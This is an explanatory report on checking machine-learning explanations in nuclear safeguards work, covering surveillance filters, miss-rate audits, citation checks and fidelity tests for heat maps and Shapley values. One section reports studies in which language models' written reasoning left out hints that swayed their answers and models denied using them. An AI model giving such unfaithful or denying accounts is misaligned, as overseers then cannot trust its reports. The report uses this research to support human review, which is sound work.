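similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the products, and the bottom line multiplies their lengths. The answer is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. If the nearest pictures all show casks on a trolley, the reviewer has some idea of what the model treats as similar. If they show an empty hall with the lights on, the reviewer has good reason to doubt the flag.

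Some training picture is always the nearest, even when none looks much like the new one, so the reviewer also needs to see how similar the two are. It also helps to see the nearest picture with the opposite label, because the model might have scored the flagged image as almost equally similar to a picture of an empty hall. Most classifiers don't reach their result by looking up the nearest picture, so for them the example is a post-hoc explanation and may have had little to do with the score. The part-matching networks that Rudin suggests are an exception, because they use the comparison to classify the image.

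Named concepts come closest to telling a reviewer what the model found. Koh and colleagues, in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), trained networks to score concepts that people had named and then to calculate the answer from those scores alone. On knee X-rays and bird photographs, these networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones. A cask model might use this rule:

score = 0.3 × cylinder + 0.4 × lifting lugs + 0.3 × hanging from crane

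Suppose the model gives an image 0.9 for the cylinder, 0.9 for the lugs and 1.0 for the crane. The overall score is 0.93, above the threshold of 0.80, so the image is flagged. The inspector looks at the picture, sees a smooth drum with no lugs, and sets the lug score to zero. The overall score falls to 0.57 and the flag disappears. An inspector can't correct the model this way with a heat map or a box.

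The drawback is that somebody has to label every concept in the training pictures, and the explanation can't include a concept missing from the list. The concept names can also mislead. If lugs nearly always appear with a yellow trolley, the "lifting lugs" score may be measuring the trolley, so the team has to test each concept on pictures where it and the objects that usually accompany it appear separately.

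A team with an existing network can use TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which Kim and colleagues published in 2018. The analyst collects pictures with and without lifting lugs and finds the direction in the network's internal numbers that separates the two groups. TCAV then calculates the share of cask pictures whose cask score would rise if those numbers moved slightly in that direction. The result describes cask pictures in general, so it is more useful to a supervisor judging the tool than to an inspector checking one picture.

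### The Joint Research Centre's surveillance tool

Euratom's inspectors use a tool that starts from examples they choose themselves. *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) calls it the Next Generation Model Trainer. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, developed it because no ready-made model recognises the relevant objects, which vary greatly between facilities. *Interactive Deep Model Tuning for Surveillance Review* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez Belenguer and colleagues, 2023) points out that the footage is also too sensitive to send to an outside labelling company.

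The tool trains a separate model for each camera and each area of interest, such as the gate of a fuel pond. A large vision network, already trained on other images, turns each frame into an embedding. A much smaller classifier then learns from the inspector's labels to separate relevant frames from irrelevant ones. Two techniques reduce the number of frames the inspector has to label. Active learning selects which frames to label next, typically those whose classification is least certain. Label propagation copies a label to similar frames.

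Copying labels can also spread a mistake. Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues (2024), in *Active learning for image retrieval via visual similarity metrics and semantic features*, tried to limit this by comparing the appearance of pictures as well as their embeddings. Their earlier version of the method classifies each frame as similar to or different from a picture the inspector chose, and can be trained for one camera in minutes. The inspector can search for an object that no existing model has a label for.

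This way of training makes flags easier to explain. An inspector can show a colleague the frames labelled "relevant" and say that the model was trained to find similar ones. The Agency and Euratom should keep those labels with the model, because the next inspector will need them and they are the only full record of what "relevant" meant for that camera. They also can't assume a model that works at one camera will work at another, since each camera's model learns from different labels.

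The 2024 paper reports that the method had high precision (the share of returned frames that were relevant) and high recall (the share of relevant frames that were returned) on three tasks from a nuclear facility. Casado-Coscolla and colleagues ran a validation campaign for the current tool at the inspectorates, and the paper's co-authors include staff of the IAEA and the Commission's energy department. According to the Joint Research Centre, each model is first trained quickly on limited data and then tested at length with the inspectors, and Euratom is now introducing the tool at installations across the EU.

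The centre's reported 98% cut comes from an example in which the number of events for close manual review over six months fell from 700 to 11. This measures the inspectors' workload, not the tool's accuracy, since a filter that kept 11 events at random would achieve the same cut. The centre also says that the tool still finds everything that matters, but its public account gives no miss rate. Evidence for that claim would have to come from the 689 events that the tool filtered out.

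### Why an event was not flagged

If a count of spent fuel comes up short in June, the State evaluation group may ask why the filter flagged nothing in March. Several answers are possible, and each depends on records kept since March.

| What may have happened | Record that would show it |
|---|---|
| The camera didn't capture the event, for example because something blocked the view | Original images and the camera's status log |
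| The event took place outside the area the model covers | The boundaries of the area in force that day |
| The model gave it a score below the threshold | Scores for all images, with the model version and threshold |
| The software merged it with another event | The grouping rule and the times of both events |
| The model flagged it and an inspector dismissed it | The inspector's decision and notes |

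In an undated description of VideoZoom, an earlier review tool, the Joint Research Centre explains that filtering by area of interest works for regular processes but can miss irregular activity, which may happen elsewhere in the picture. VideoZoom therefore detected changes across the whole image and, to keep their number manageable, summarised them in four layers of increasing detail, the last of which was the original video. An organisation that uses one model per area could also run a whole-image tool like this. The inspector would have more to review, but the tool would also check the parts of the picture where nobody had expected activity.

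If the image was scored but the score was too low, a heat map explains little, because it shows what raised the score and very little did. The nearest labelled pictures are more useful. They might show that the model placed a covered cask among pictures of routine cleaning because every cask in the training set was uncovered. The inspector can then label some covered casks, retrain the model and rerun it on all the footage from that camera, in case it missed others.

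The text-search tools of Puyleart and colleagues compare embeddings of a typed description and of pictures, and a person judges the results. A search like this can always return a best match, even when no picture shows the object, and it may rank the right picture too low for anyone to see it. An inspector who searches for "cask on a trolley" and finds nothing therefore cannot conclude that there was no cask.

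### Auditing what the filter discards

An organisation can estimate how much a filter misses by taking a random sample of the discarded events and having people review them. If a share p of the discarded events is relevant, the probability of finding none in a sample of 300 is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If 300 randomly chosen events contain nothing relevant, the 95% upper bound on the share missed is about 1%, or roughly 3 divided by the sample size.

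The 1% is a share of the discarded events, and the share of relevant events that the filter missed can be much higher. At the Joint Research Centre's example figures, 100 cameras produce 70,000 events, and the filter keeps 1,100 and discards 68,900. One per cent of the discarded events is about 690. Even if all 1,100 events it kept were relevant, the filter could have missed 690 of 1,790 relevant events, or nearly four in ten, despite a clean audit. To lower the bound to one in ten thousand, or about seven events, the reviewers would need a clean sample of about 30,000 discarded events.

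An organisation learns even less from auditing single pictures instead of events. According to the Joint Research Centre's description of VideoZoom, less than 0.01% of the images in a surveillance stream are relevant. A filter that discarded every picture would therefore pass an audit of 300 random pictures at least 97% of the time.

The result also depends on how people carry out the audit. Someone other than the filter's developers should draw the sample at random, and the reviewers shouldn't know the scores. If reviewers recognise only 80% of the relevant events, the bound rises from 1% to about 1.25%. The sample should include some stretches of footage in which the software detected no event, because a sample of detected events can't reveal activity the software missed. If the reviewers find one relevant event among the 300, the bound rises to about 1.6%, but finding out why the filter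 discarded it is more urgent than recalculating the bound.

The team can sample discarded footage more efficiently by concentrating on images where misses are likely, such as those that scored just below the threshold or were recorded in weeks when the plant was moving fuel. It should report the results for those groups separately, because they don't represent the rest of the discarded footage. To measure the miss rate, the team also has to run the filter on footage with known relevant events. It can then tell the evaluation group how often the filter misses an event like the one in question and how much of the discarded footage people have checked.

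### Finding the passage behind an answer

Analysts who study open sources have to trace each claim to a document. Wilson, Duskin and colleagues at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) tried to automate part of this in *Artificial Judgement Assistance from teXt (AJAX)* (2021). Their tool answers a question and then looks for text that supports the answer. In PNNL's *Detecting Nuclear Threats with Artificial Reasoning* (2022), Megha Subramanian, one of the developers, described the tool as still in its early stages, and language models have advanced greatly since then. But the experiment clearly shows that an answer may not be based on the text cited for it.

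The team took a public collection of Wikipedia paragraphs and questions and inserted invented sentences linking people and places to nuclear equipment. It then trained BERT, an early language model from Google, on the altered text and tested it with fill-in-the-blank questions. When asked where bellows seals are made, the trained model answered "Boston", the invented location, with a probability of 0.84. Without this training, BERT answered "Mt" with a probability of 0.13. To check that the model had learned the link rather than just the item's name, the team added meaningless sentences that mentioned the item but no person or place. These did not reduce the model's ability to recall the answers.

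A separate step finds the source. It turns the question and every paragraph into lists of numbers and returns the paragraph most similar to the question. The team compared three ways of making the lists. TF-IDF, the oldest, counts words and gives more weight to rare ones. In its simplest form, the weight of a word is

weight = (times the word appears in the paragraph) × log(N / n)

where N is the number of paragraphs and n the number that contain the word. A word found in every paragraph gets a weight of zero. The other two methods used numbers from BERT and from Sentence-BERT, a version designed for comparing sentences. The table shows how often the top result was a correct paragraph.

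| Test | TF-IDF | BERT | Sentence-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 182 ordinary questions, one correct paragraph each | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| 85 questions about the invented facts, 32 correct paragraphs out of 160 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.82 |

Picking a paragraph at random would have succeeded 20% of the time in the second test, so BERT's 27% was barely better than chance. Word counting did at least as well as the neural methods, probably partly because the questions used the same equipment names as the inserted sentences. This result supports the later advice of the IAEA's workshop participants that the Agency consider smaller, more transparent models for finding information. However, both tests were small, and Wilson and colleagues expected the task to be much harder with the full collection of more than 20,000 paragraphs.

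The paper describes the retrieved paragraph as giving insight into how the model reached its answer. This overstates the method, which searches with the question and never examines how BERT produced the answer. The model could answer "Boston" while the search returned a paragraph about Houston. This may not matter much to an analyst, because a paragraph that supports the claim is better evidence than any account of the model's workings. But the paragraph shouldn't be presented as the reason for the model's answer.

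Newer systems usually reverse the order. In retrieval-augmented generation, the software first finds passages, and a language model then writes an answer using those passages as input. The IAEA workshop's summary notes that this approach provides references to source documents, but that there is always some risk of an incorrect answer. The model can misread a passage or add something from its training that is not in the passages.

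### Checking a citation

A citation can point to a real document that does not support the claim. Suppose an answer includes the claim "Company A delivered 12 vacuum pumps to Institute B in 2024" and cites a real trade report. The cited page reads "Institute B asked Company A in 2024 for a quotation for 12 vacuum pumps". Every name and number matches, but the page records only an enquiry.

An analyst who checks the citation should therefore open the version of the original document that the system used and confirm that it contains the passage. If the system translated the passage, someone who knows the language should read the original. The analyst then compares the claim with the passage, checking who did what to whom, when, and whether it happened or was only planned, suspected or denied. The analyst may also need to read the rest of the page, since the next paragraph might report that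 the institute cancelled the order.

A system may also attach one citation to a paragraph that makes five claims. The analyst should look for support for each claim separately. Checking only a few claims is risky in long answers. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being properly supported, an answer with 20 claims has only a 36% chance of being fully supported.

A correctly cited source may still be unreliable. Five news stories that all repeat one press release count as a single source. A list of citations also doesn't show the passages that the search missed, including any that contradict the answer. In AJAX's first test, the best methods returned the wrong paragraph for about 16 of the 182 questions. An analyst can repeat the search with other words and look for evidence against the claim. A report should say "our search found no record of a delivery" rather than "there was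 no delivery".

### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can also write reasons for its answer, such as "I marked this report as relevant because it mentions maraging steel, which is used in centrifuges". These reasons appeal to people without AI training because they are easy to read. But the model generates them the same way as the rest of its text, and they can leave out what determined the answer.

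Researchers at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions with a hint added, such as a remark that an expert favoured one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the change, so the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so a reviewer shouldn't take a detailed explanation as a sign of an accurate one.

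*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) tested models without hints, asking whether X was larger than Y and, separately, whether Y was larger than X. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and gave plausible reasons each time. GPT-4o mini, a small model, justified contradictory answers in this way at a rate of 13%, compared with only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did very well on this test but badly on the one with hints, so a model's reasons can be consistent without being complete.

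Asking the model what influenced it may not help either. *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning* (Walden, 2026) extended the hint experiment. Models denied relying on hints that the experiments showed they had used, even when asked directly about unusual content in the question.

All three studies used short questions with answers that researchers could compare, and some of the models tested are now old. The studies' percentages therefore don't predict how often a current model would give misleading reasons about a trade document. Studies by AI developers have generally found that a model's written reasoning helps people detect problems, especially on tasks too hard for the model to solve without it, but isn't reliable enough to be the only check.

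The experiments suggest two checks an analyst can try. Suppose a file on a shipment includes a colleague's note reading "probably diversion", and the model rates the shipment suspicious, giving the quantity and the route as its reasons. The analyst can delete the note and run the model again, several times if its answers vary. If the rating drops, the note influenced it, even though the written reasons don't mention it. The analyst can also ask the model for evidence that the shipment was routine. If the model argues just as confidently for that, the analyst has points to check on both sides but no reason to prefer either conclusion.

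Some systems use a language model to explain another model's flag, for example by turning a detector's score and heat map into a sentence. It has no access to the detector's workings beyond what the software passes to it. If the language model writes that the detector "recognised the lifting lugs", it has added a detail that the heat map can't provide. A template filled in by ordinary software, such as "cask detector, score 0.83, threshold 0.80, area: pond gate", is duller but contains only what the detector reported.

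## Testing whether an explanation is true to the model

A heat map or a set of Shapley values, unlike a bare score, is a claim about how the model reached its output. A reviewer can't check that claim just by looking at the map or the values.

People tend to judge a heat map by whether it covers the part of the picture they would have looked at themselves, but this test is unreliable. An inspector who sees a cask under the bright patch will probably conclude that the model recognised the cask. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed the problem by comparing heat maps with the output of an edge detector, an old image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector would outline a cask or a railing without using any model or training data, yet its pictures look strikingly like those from several explanation methods.

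A team has to assess its explanations at Level 2 and above of Sandia's scheme. It can use the five tests below, preferably on data from the site where inspectors will use the model. Each test misses some faults that another can catch, so passing one test is not enough.

### Randomise the weights

A network's weights are the numbers set during training. If the team replaces them with random numbers, the network can no longer recognise casks, so a faithful explanation of its output should change completely. The team makes a heat map for a flagged image, randomises the layer nearest the output and makes a new map, then repeats this layer by layer until the whole network is random.

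To compare two maps, the team can rank the regions of the picture by brightness in each and calculate the rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a region's two ranks and n is the number of regions. A result of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and a result near 0 means they have no relationship. In this invented example, two explanation methods give the same ranking for the trained network but different rankings after its weights are randomized.

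| Region | Rank, trained network | Method A, random weights | Method B, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cask | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Trolley | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Crane | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Floor | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Wall | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Rank correlation with trained network | | 0.9 | −0.1 |

Method A fails because it still highlights the cask for a network that has learned nothing, while Method B passes. A real test needs many more regions and images, since five regions can easily line up by chance.

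Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on Inception v3, a large network trained on photographs, randomising it in 17 steps. They also tested smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Plain saliency maps and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed however much of the network was random. Guided Backpropagation is a variant of saliency mapping that discards negative signals inside the network, and Guided Grad-CAM combines it with Grad-CAM.

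Integrated gradients, which adds up a network's sensitivity along a path from a reference image to the real one, gave mixed results. The positive and negative values changed almost immediately, but the outline of a bird in one photograph was still visible after several steps. An analyst judging those maps by eye could easily have accepted them.

In a second version of the test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they reproduced more than 95% of them, which was possible only by memorisation. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, although the network had learned no connection between digits and labels.

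Whether a method passes can depend on how the team measures similarity. By one common measure of image similarity, Grad-CAM's maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as the maps from the methods that failed. The team should therefore choose the measure and the pass mark before the test.

Whether a method passes can also depend on the pictures used in the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes the case against Guided Backpropagation. Its experiments used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and both Guided Backpropagation and plain saliency maps passed. A safeguards team should therefore test on pictures that contain a cask and something equally prominent, because almost any method will highlight the only object in an otherwise empty hall.

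Researchers still use the test. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends both versions to models that draw bounding boxes, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the weight test to a new kind of image network. The 2025 paper found little similarity between maps before and after randomisation and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. That inference is too strong, because a pass shows only that the map depends on the weights. A pattern of dots calculated from the weights by an arbitrary formula would also pass.

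### Delete the highlighted parts

If the highlighted parts of an image raised the model's score, covering them should lower it. Suppose an image scores 0.92. A team covers the brightest 10% of the heat map, and the score falls to 0.35. It then covers random patches of the same total size instead, and the score averages 0.88 over 20 trials. The explanation passes because the drop of 0.57 is much larger than the average drop of 0.04 for random patches.

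Covering part of an image can itself distort the result. A grey box in the middle of a fuel hall is unlike anything in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone. Surveillance cameras are fixed, so the team can usually fill the gap with the same patch from a frame in which the hall was empty. Bandstra and colleagues did something similar when they inserted a background band into spectra.

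A correct explanation can also fail this test. If the model can recognise a cask from either its lugs or the crane above it, covering only the lugs may leave the score unchanged. Ribeiro and colleagues found that removing one feature at a time often had no effect on a decision tree's prediction. The team should therefore cover the highlighted parts together as well as separately. LIME and Kernel SHAP calculate their explanations by removing parts of the input, so they have an advantage if the test fills the gaps in the same way.

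*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes a stricter version called Remove and Retrain. Testers delete the features that the explanation ranks highest, retrain the model on the remaining data and measure how much accuracy it loses. Because the new model was trained on data with the same gaps, the gaps no longer distort its scores. But few buyers of commercial software can retrain it, and the test evaluates the new model rather than the one that raised the flag.

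The weight test is still needed after a good result here. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, notes that some methods did very well on other quality measures but failed the randomisation tests.

### Plant a known cue

Nobody knows the correct explanation for an ordinary flag, but a team can create test cases where the correct explanation is known. Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple classifiers on product reviews and let them use at most ten words from any review, so the researchers knew which words mattered. LIME found over 90% of those words on average. That is a good result, but these classifiers were much simpler than an image network.

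They also ran the best-known experiment on misleading cues, using a classifier much like the husky and wolf program that Grimes described. They trained it on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 new photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever the bottom of the picture showed snow or a light background, whatever the animal looked like.

The team then showed ten of the classifier's predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students saw LIME explanations that highlighted the snow, only three trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned snow. The experiment had no comparison group, so some students might have noticed the snow on a second look anyway. But the change is large, and LIME highlighted the cue the researchers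 had planted.

A safeguards model could learn to recognise a camera instead of a container. Suppose almost all the training pictures with containers come from facility A, where the camera prints the date in yellow in the bottom left corner. The pictures without containers come from facility B, where the date is in white at the top. A network can sort these pictures almost perfectly by checking for yellow text. It will do just as well on test pictures from the same two cameras, then fail on pictures from facility C.

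Ribeiro and colleagues found a real fault of this kind in a classifier that sorted online discussions into Christianity and atheism. It was right 94% of the time on held-out messages from the same collection but only 57.3% on websites about the same subjects. One of its cues was "Posting", a word in the message headers that almost always appeared in the atheism group in the training data.

To check the container model, the team can paste facility A's yellow date onto 100 pictures of the empty hall at facility B. If the average score rises from 0.05 to 0.85, the model is relying on the date. The explanations for nearly all of those pictures should then highlight the bottom left corner. The team also needs a control, such as a second model trained on pictures with the dates cropped out. If the explanation method highlights the corner for that model too, it probably highlights any bright text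 and has failed the test.

This test covers only the cues that somebody thought to plant. A heat map would also be a poor way to find some differences between cameras, such as a slight colour tint over the whole picture. Holding back all the pictures from one facility for testing is a better way to find such differences, because a drop in accuracy reveals a problem even when nobody has guessed the cause.

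The hint experiments at Anthropic used planted cues to test the reasons that language models write, and those reasons usually left the cue out.

### Repeat with slightly changed inputs

An inspector who has to repeat an explanation to a manager can't use one that changes whenever the lighting flickers. To test for this, the team changes the input by no more than normal variation, for instance by taking the next frame or a second radiation measurement, and explains the result again. If the score has barely changed, the leading features and their directions should be the same. With LIME or a sampled version of SHAP, the team should also rerun the explanation on the same input with a different random seed.

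In the earlier border example, a second pass might record 225 or 255 counts in the uranium window instead of 240. The window's share of the score, compared with background, would then be 0.49 or 0.61 instead of 0.55. The total count rate's share would be 0.23 or 0.27, so the window would still be the main reason for the score and the explanation would pass the test.

An edge detector would also pass this test easily, because the edges of a cask hardly move between frames. An explanation can therefore be stable and still be wrong every time. And a change in the explanation may be correct if the model itself behaves differently on either side of a threshold.

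Stability under ordinary noise is also weak evidence that an explanation can withstand deliberate manipulation. Krishna and colleagues cite earlier studies in which attackers manipulated LIME and SHAP explanations. If the operator of a facility could influence the images or the software, the team needs separate security tests.

### Compare methods

Many analysts run two explanation methods and feel reassured when the results match. Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often found that methods disagreed. They cared most about whether the methods chose the same top features, put them in the same order and gave them the same direction. The simplest measure is

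feature agreement = (number of top k features that both methods share) / k

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets. The results depended heavily on the type of data:

- For a neural network trained on criminal records with seven features, ten of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in partly opposite orders, giving a negative rank correlation.
- For news articles, most pairs gave fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words the same rank.
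- For photographs divided into regions, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a feature agreement of 0.95. When the team compared individual pixels instead, the rank correlation between two gradient methods was 0.001.

Feature agreement can be high by chance alone. The criminal-records test compared the top five of seven features, and two random choices of five would share 71% of their features on average. A team should first calculate the agreement expected by chance, then require a clearly higher figure.

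In a second study, Krishna and colleagues asked 25 people to choose between conflicting explanations. About a third of their reasons concerned the theory behind the method or how recent it was, and another third were that one explanation better fitted their intuition. Fourteen participants had met such conflicts in their own work, but only two of them suggested measuring fidelity. Choosing the explanation that feels right selects for plausibility, which was also the problem with the edge detector.

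No single explanation method is always preferable. In *SoK*, Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2023) tested nine methods on system logs, malware and manipulated images. Methods that trace signals back through the network found the relevant inputs better than LIME and SHAP did. Bandstra and colleagues found roughly the opposite on gamma-ray spectra.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree about it. This could produce a model that is easier to explain, but agreement is much weaker evidence that the explanations are faithful once a team has trained for it.

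Even without such training, LIME and Kernel SHAP may agree because both work by removing parts of the input, so they could share the same error. When methods disagree, the team should check whether the methods used the same reference before concluding that one is wrong. If they did, the team should use the other four tests to choose between them, or present neither.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

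SHAP can calculate its shares perfectly and still mislead a reviewer who reads them as predictions. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved this for a large group of methods. Their main theorem rests on conditions that are common in practice:

- The shares add up to the difference between the model's score and its average score on the reference data.
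- If the model simply adds up a separate effect for each feature, each share depends only on that feature's own effect.
- The user wants to know how the model behaves close to the flagged case, and the reference includes values further away.
- The model is flexible enough to behave one way near the case and another way elsewhere, as almost any practical neural network is.

SHAP and integrated gradients meet the first two conditions. When all four hold, no rule for interpreting the shares is guaranteed to be more accurate than guessing on questions such as "would the score rise if this feature rose?"

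For example, suppose two models use the count as their only feature, and both score 0.10 at the background level of 100 counts and 0.90 at a lorry's 240 counts. The first model's score keeps rising above 240 counts, while the second's peaks at 0.98 at 200 counts and is already falling at 240. The shares must add up to the 0.80 difference between the two scores, so the single feature gets 0.80 in both models. An officer who takes this to mean that a few more counts would raise the score is right about the first model but wrong about the second.

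The theorem concerns the worst case, and explanations could be more reliable for real models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks on eight standard datasets. They measured how well explanation methods could predict whether raising a feature's value would raise the model's score, and whether the model was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was comparable to guessing. The image result matters less to inspectors because they look at whole regions, while the researchers treated each pixel as a separate feature.

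Linear models are an exception, because these methods recover their behaviour exactly. Constraining what a network may learn can also help. The partly isotonic network that Roblin, Dougniaux and colleagues built for plutonium monitors could not behave like the second model, provided the window count was one of the constrained inputs.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that ordinary attributions can fail even for very simple functions when features are correlated. It proposes giving shares of the prediction to groups of features instead, which suits the two tanks whose levels should move together.

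Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct remedy: deciding exactly what one wants to know and running the model many times to find out. For the lorry, an analyst can keep the total count fixed, try 20 values between 200 and 280 in the uranium window, and plot the scores to see whether they rise or fall. The number of runs needed grows quickly with the number of features. In one of their examples, checking whether a model is sensitive to small changes in ten features takes about 20,000 runs, even assuming a limit on how fast the score can change. A fast model can complete these in minutes.

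### Sandia's SAGE project

*SAGE Intrusion Detection System* (Smith, Bays and colleagues, 2021) describes a Sandia project that measured the fidelity of explanations and studied how people used them. The team used cybersecurity data because people can't judge it intuitively, which is also true of many process readings.

The SAGE team defined fidelity using Shapley values and found that every explanation method it investigated was inconsistent with the model being explained. The team attributed this to shortcuts that make the methods faster, mainly the assumptions that features are independent and interact in simple, linear ways.

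As a rough example of such a comparison, the exact Shapley values for the two-feature lorry were 0.55 and 0.25, while LIME gave 0.60 and 0.30. LIME ranked the features correctly but made both look more important. An exact calculation for 20 features takes about a million runs of the model, so a team that groups its readings into 20 or fewer features often has enough computing time to check a faster method against the exact values.

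Given Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, a Shapley-based measure seems to test less than it appeared to in 2021. It can show whether a method divides the score according to game theory, but even if the method matched the Shapley values exactly, an officer might still be unable to use it to predict how the score would change if the count rose.

SAGE used separate measures to judge whether to trust a single prediction. These were based on the geometry of the data, meaning where the new case lies in relation to other cases. One simple measure is the distance from the flagged case to the nearest training examples, together with the share of those examples that have the same label. If a new design of cask is far from everything in the training set, a score of 0.95 deserves little confidence, however convincing the heat map. But a short distance doesn't make the flag correct. A picture of the empty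 hall at facility A would be close to many pictures labelled "container" because the same camera took them.

### When an explanation fails

If an explanation fails a test, the team should withhold it and give the inspector the score, the threshold and the original image. Adding a warning label to the explanation is a poor substitute, because the inspector will still see a bright patch over the cask. The team should keep the failed explanation and the test result on file for auditors. It should not try one method after another until a map looks right.

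A heat map that fails the weight test is evidence against the heat-map method but is almost no evidence about the cask, so whether the flag stands is a separate decision. If the inspector can see the cask in four consecutive frames and the declaration has no entry for that night, the flag was useful and the inquiry should continue. If nobody can check the flag independently, the team should treat it like any other unexplained alert, as a lead and not something to raise with a State.

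An explanation can also pass every test and give reason to distrust the model. In *Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning*, Hall, Gill and Schmidt (2019) describe a model for predicting credit-card defaults whose explanations clearly showed that it relied too heavily on each customer's latest repayment. They concluded that the model was explainable but probably not trustworthy.

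Similarly, if a container model relied on the yellow date, an inspector could still confirm a container by looking at the picture, but the model's score would add nothing to that check. Reviewing the footage that the model didn't flag would be more urgent, because it may have missed containers at facilities where the date is white.

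## Presenting explanations to reviewers who are not AI specialists

An explanation can pass every fidelity test and still lead a reviewer to a worse decision, because those tests don't measure how reviewers respond to it. Whether it helps depends on what people do after seeing it, especially whether they still check the image themselves. Sandia National Laboratories has run the experiments closest to safeguards work, using simulated model outputs and mostly online participants.

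### Searching for a T

Sandia's main task was a standard one from vision research. Each picture shows ten grey letters on a cloudy grey background, and the participant decides whether any of them is a T with a perfectly centred crossbar. The other letters have off-centre crossbars that make them look a little like Ls. The task takes no expertise, but it requires the same kind of visual search as looking for a particular structure in a satellite image.

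*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account. It reports five experiments and analyses the answers of about 1,400 people. Each person searched 120 pictures for the letter T, which appeared in 72 of them. In the first experiment, 37 people searched without help. In the others, a blue box marked the letter that a model had supposedly identified as a T. The researchers actually placed the boxes themselves, which let them control how often the aid was wrong and in what way. The aid could mark an L in a picture with no T (a false positive), leave a T unmarked (a false negative), or mark an L when the T was elsewhere in the picture. The instructions warned participants that the boxes might be wrong.

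*Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, a 2022 paper by Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues on the same research, reports that people answered correctly 79% of the time without help. The 2024 paper gives the figure as 80%, and people found only about three in four of the targets. Accuracy rose to 87% with an aid that was right half the time, and to 97% with one that was right 95% of the time.

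The half-right aid helped because it was much better than guessing. In that condition, 32 of the 72 boxes landed on the target, compared with the one in ten expected from random placement, and those 32 targets took almost no searching.

Gastelum and colleagues concluded that developers should aim for reasonable accuracy instead of pursuing small improvements. That advice doesn't apply directly to surveillance footage, because 60% of Sandia's pictures contained a target. In the earlier example, only 20 of the 10,000 images showed a cask, so a model that was wrong about half of the empty images would flag 4,990 of them.

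### The errors people catch

The table shows how often people gave the right answer when the aid was wrong, for three levels of overall accuracy.

| Experiment and type of error | Aid right 70% of the time | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, false positives | 94% | 97% | 89% |
| 2, missed targets | 66% | 67% | 52% |
| 3, aid makes only false positives | 78% | 74% | 64% |
| 3, aid only misses targets | 48% | 43% | 37% |
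| 4, false positives, all pictures equally important | 41% | 33% | 55% |
| 4, missed targets, all pictures equally important | 28% | 20% | 30% |

In every row, people were worse at catching the aid's missed targets than its false positives. To reject a false positive, they only had to look inside the box, but to find an unmarked target they had to search the whole picture. In experiment 2, people found 52% of the targets that the 90% aid had missed. People with no aid found about 74% of targets.

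Gastelum and colleagues also reported that people caught fewer errors of both kinds as the aid improved, and were even less likely to search for missed targets. The 2024 results are less consistent. In experiment 2, detection fell most clearly for false positives. The declines in experiment 3 were not statistically significant, and experiment 4 showed no steady decline. Matzen and colleagues suggest that the type of participant may explain this. Experiment 2 used workers with a record of good work on the recruitment site, while later participants caught fewer errors at every level. The studies therefore provide strong evidence that people overlook missed targets, but weaker evidence that a better model makes them more complacent.

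The aid still reduced the number of missed targets overall. When it was right 90% of the time, eight of the 72 targets lacked a correct box. Someone who missed those eight and no others would have missed fewer than half as many targets as a typical person without the aid. But the remaining misses are concentrated in the pictures where the model fails. If a State learned that a model couldn't recognise covered casks, it could expect inspectors using that model to overlook them too.

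Matzen and colleagues tested two ways of making people more alert. The first was to change the mix of the aid's errors. With the 90% aid, when two-thirds of the errors were false positives, people caught 89% of those and 44% of the missed targets. When only a third were false positives, the figures fell to 50% and 26%, though only the fall for false positives was statistically significant. Regularly seeing easy errors may remind people that the aid can be wrong. This is another reason to prefer a lower threshold, though not one so low that reviewers see too many false alarms and start to ignore them.

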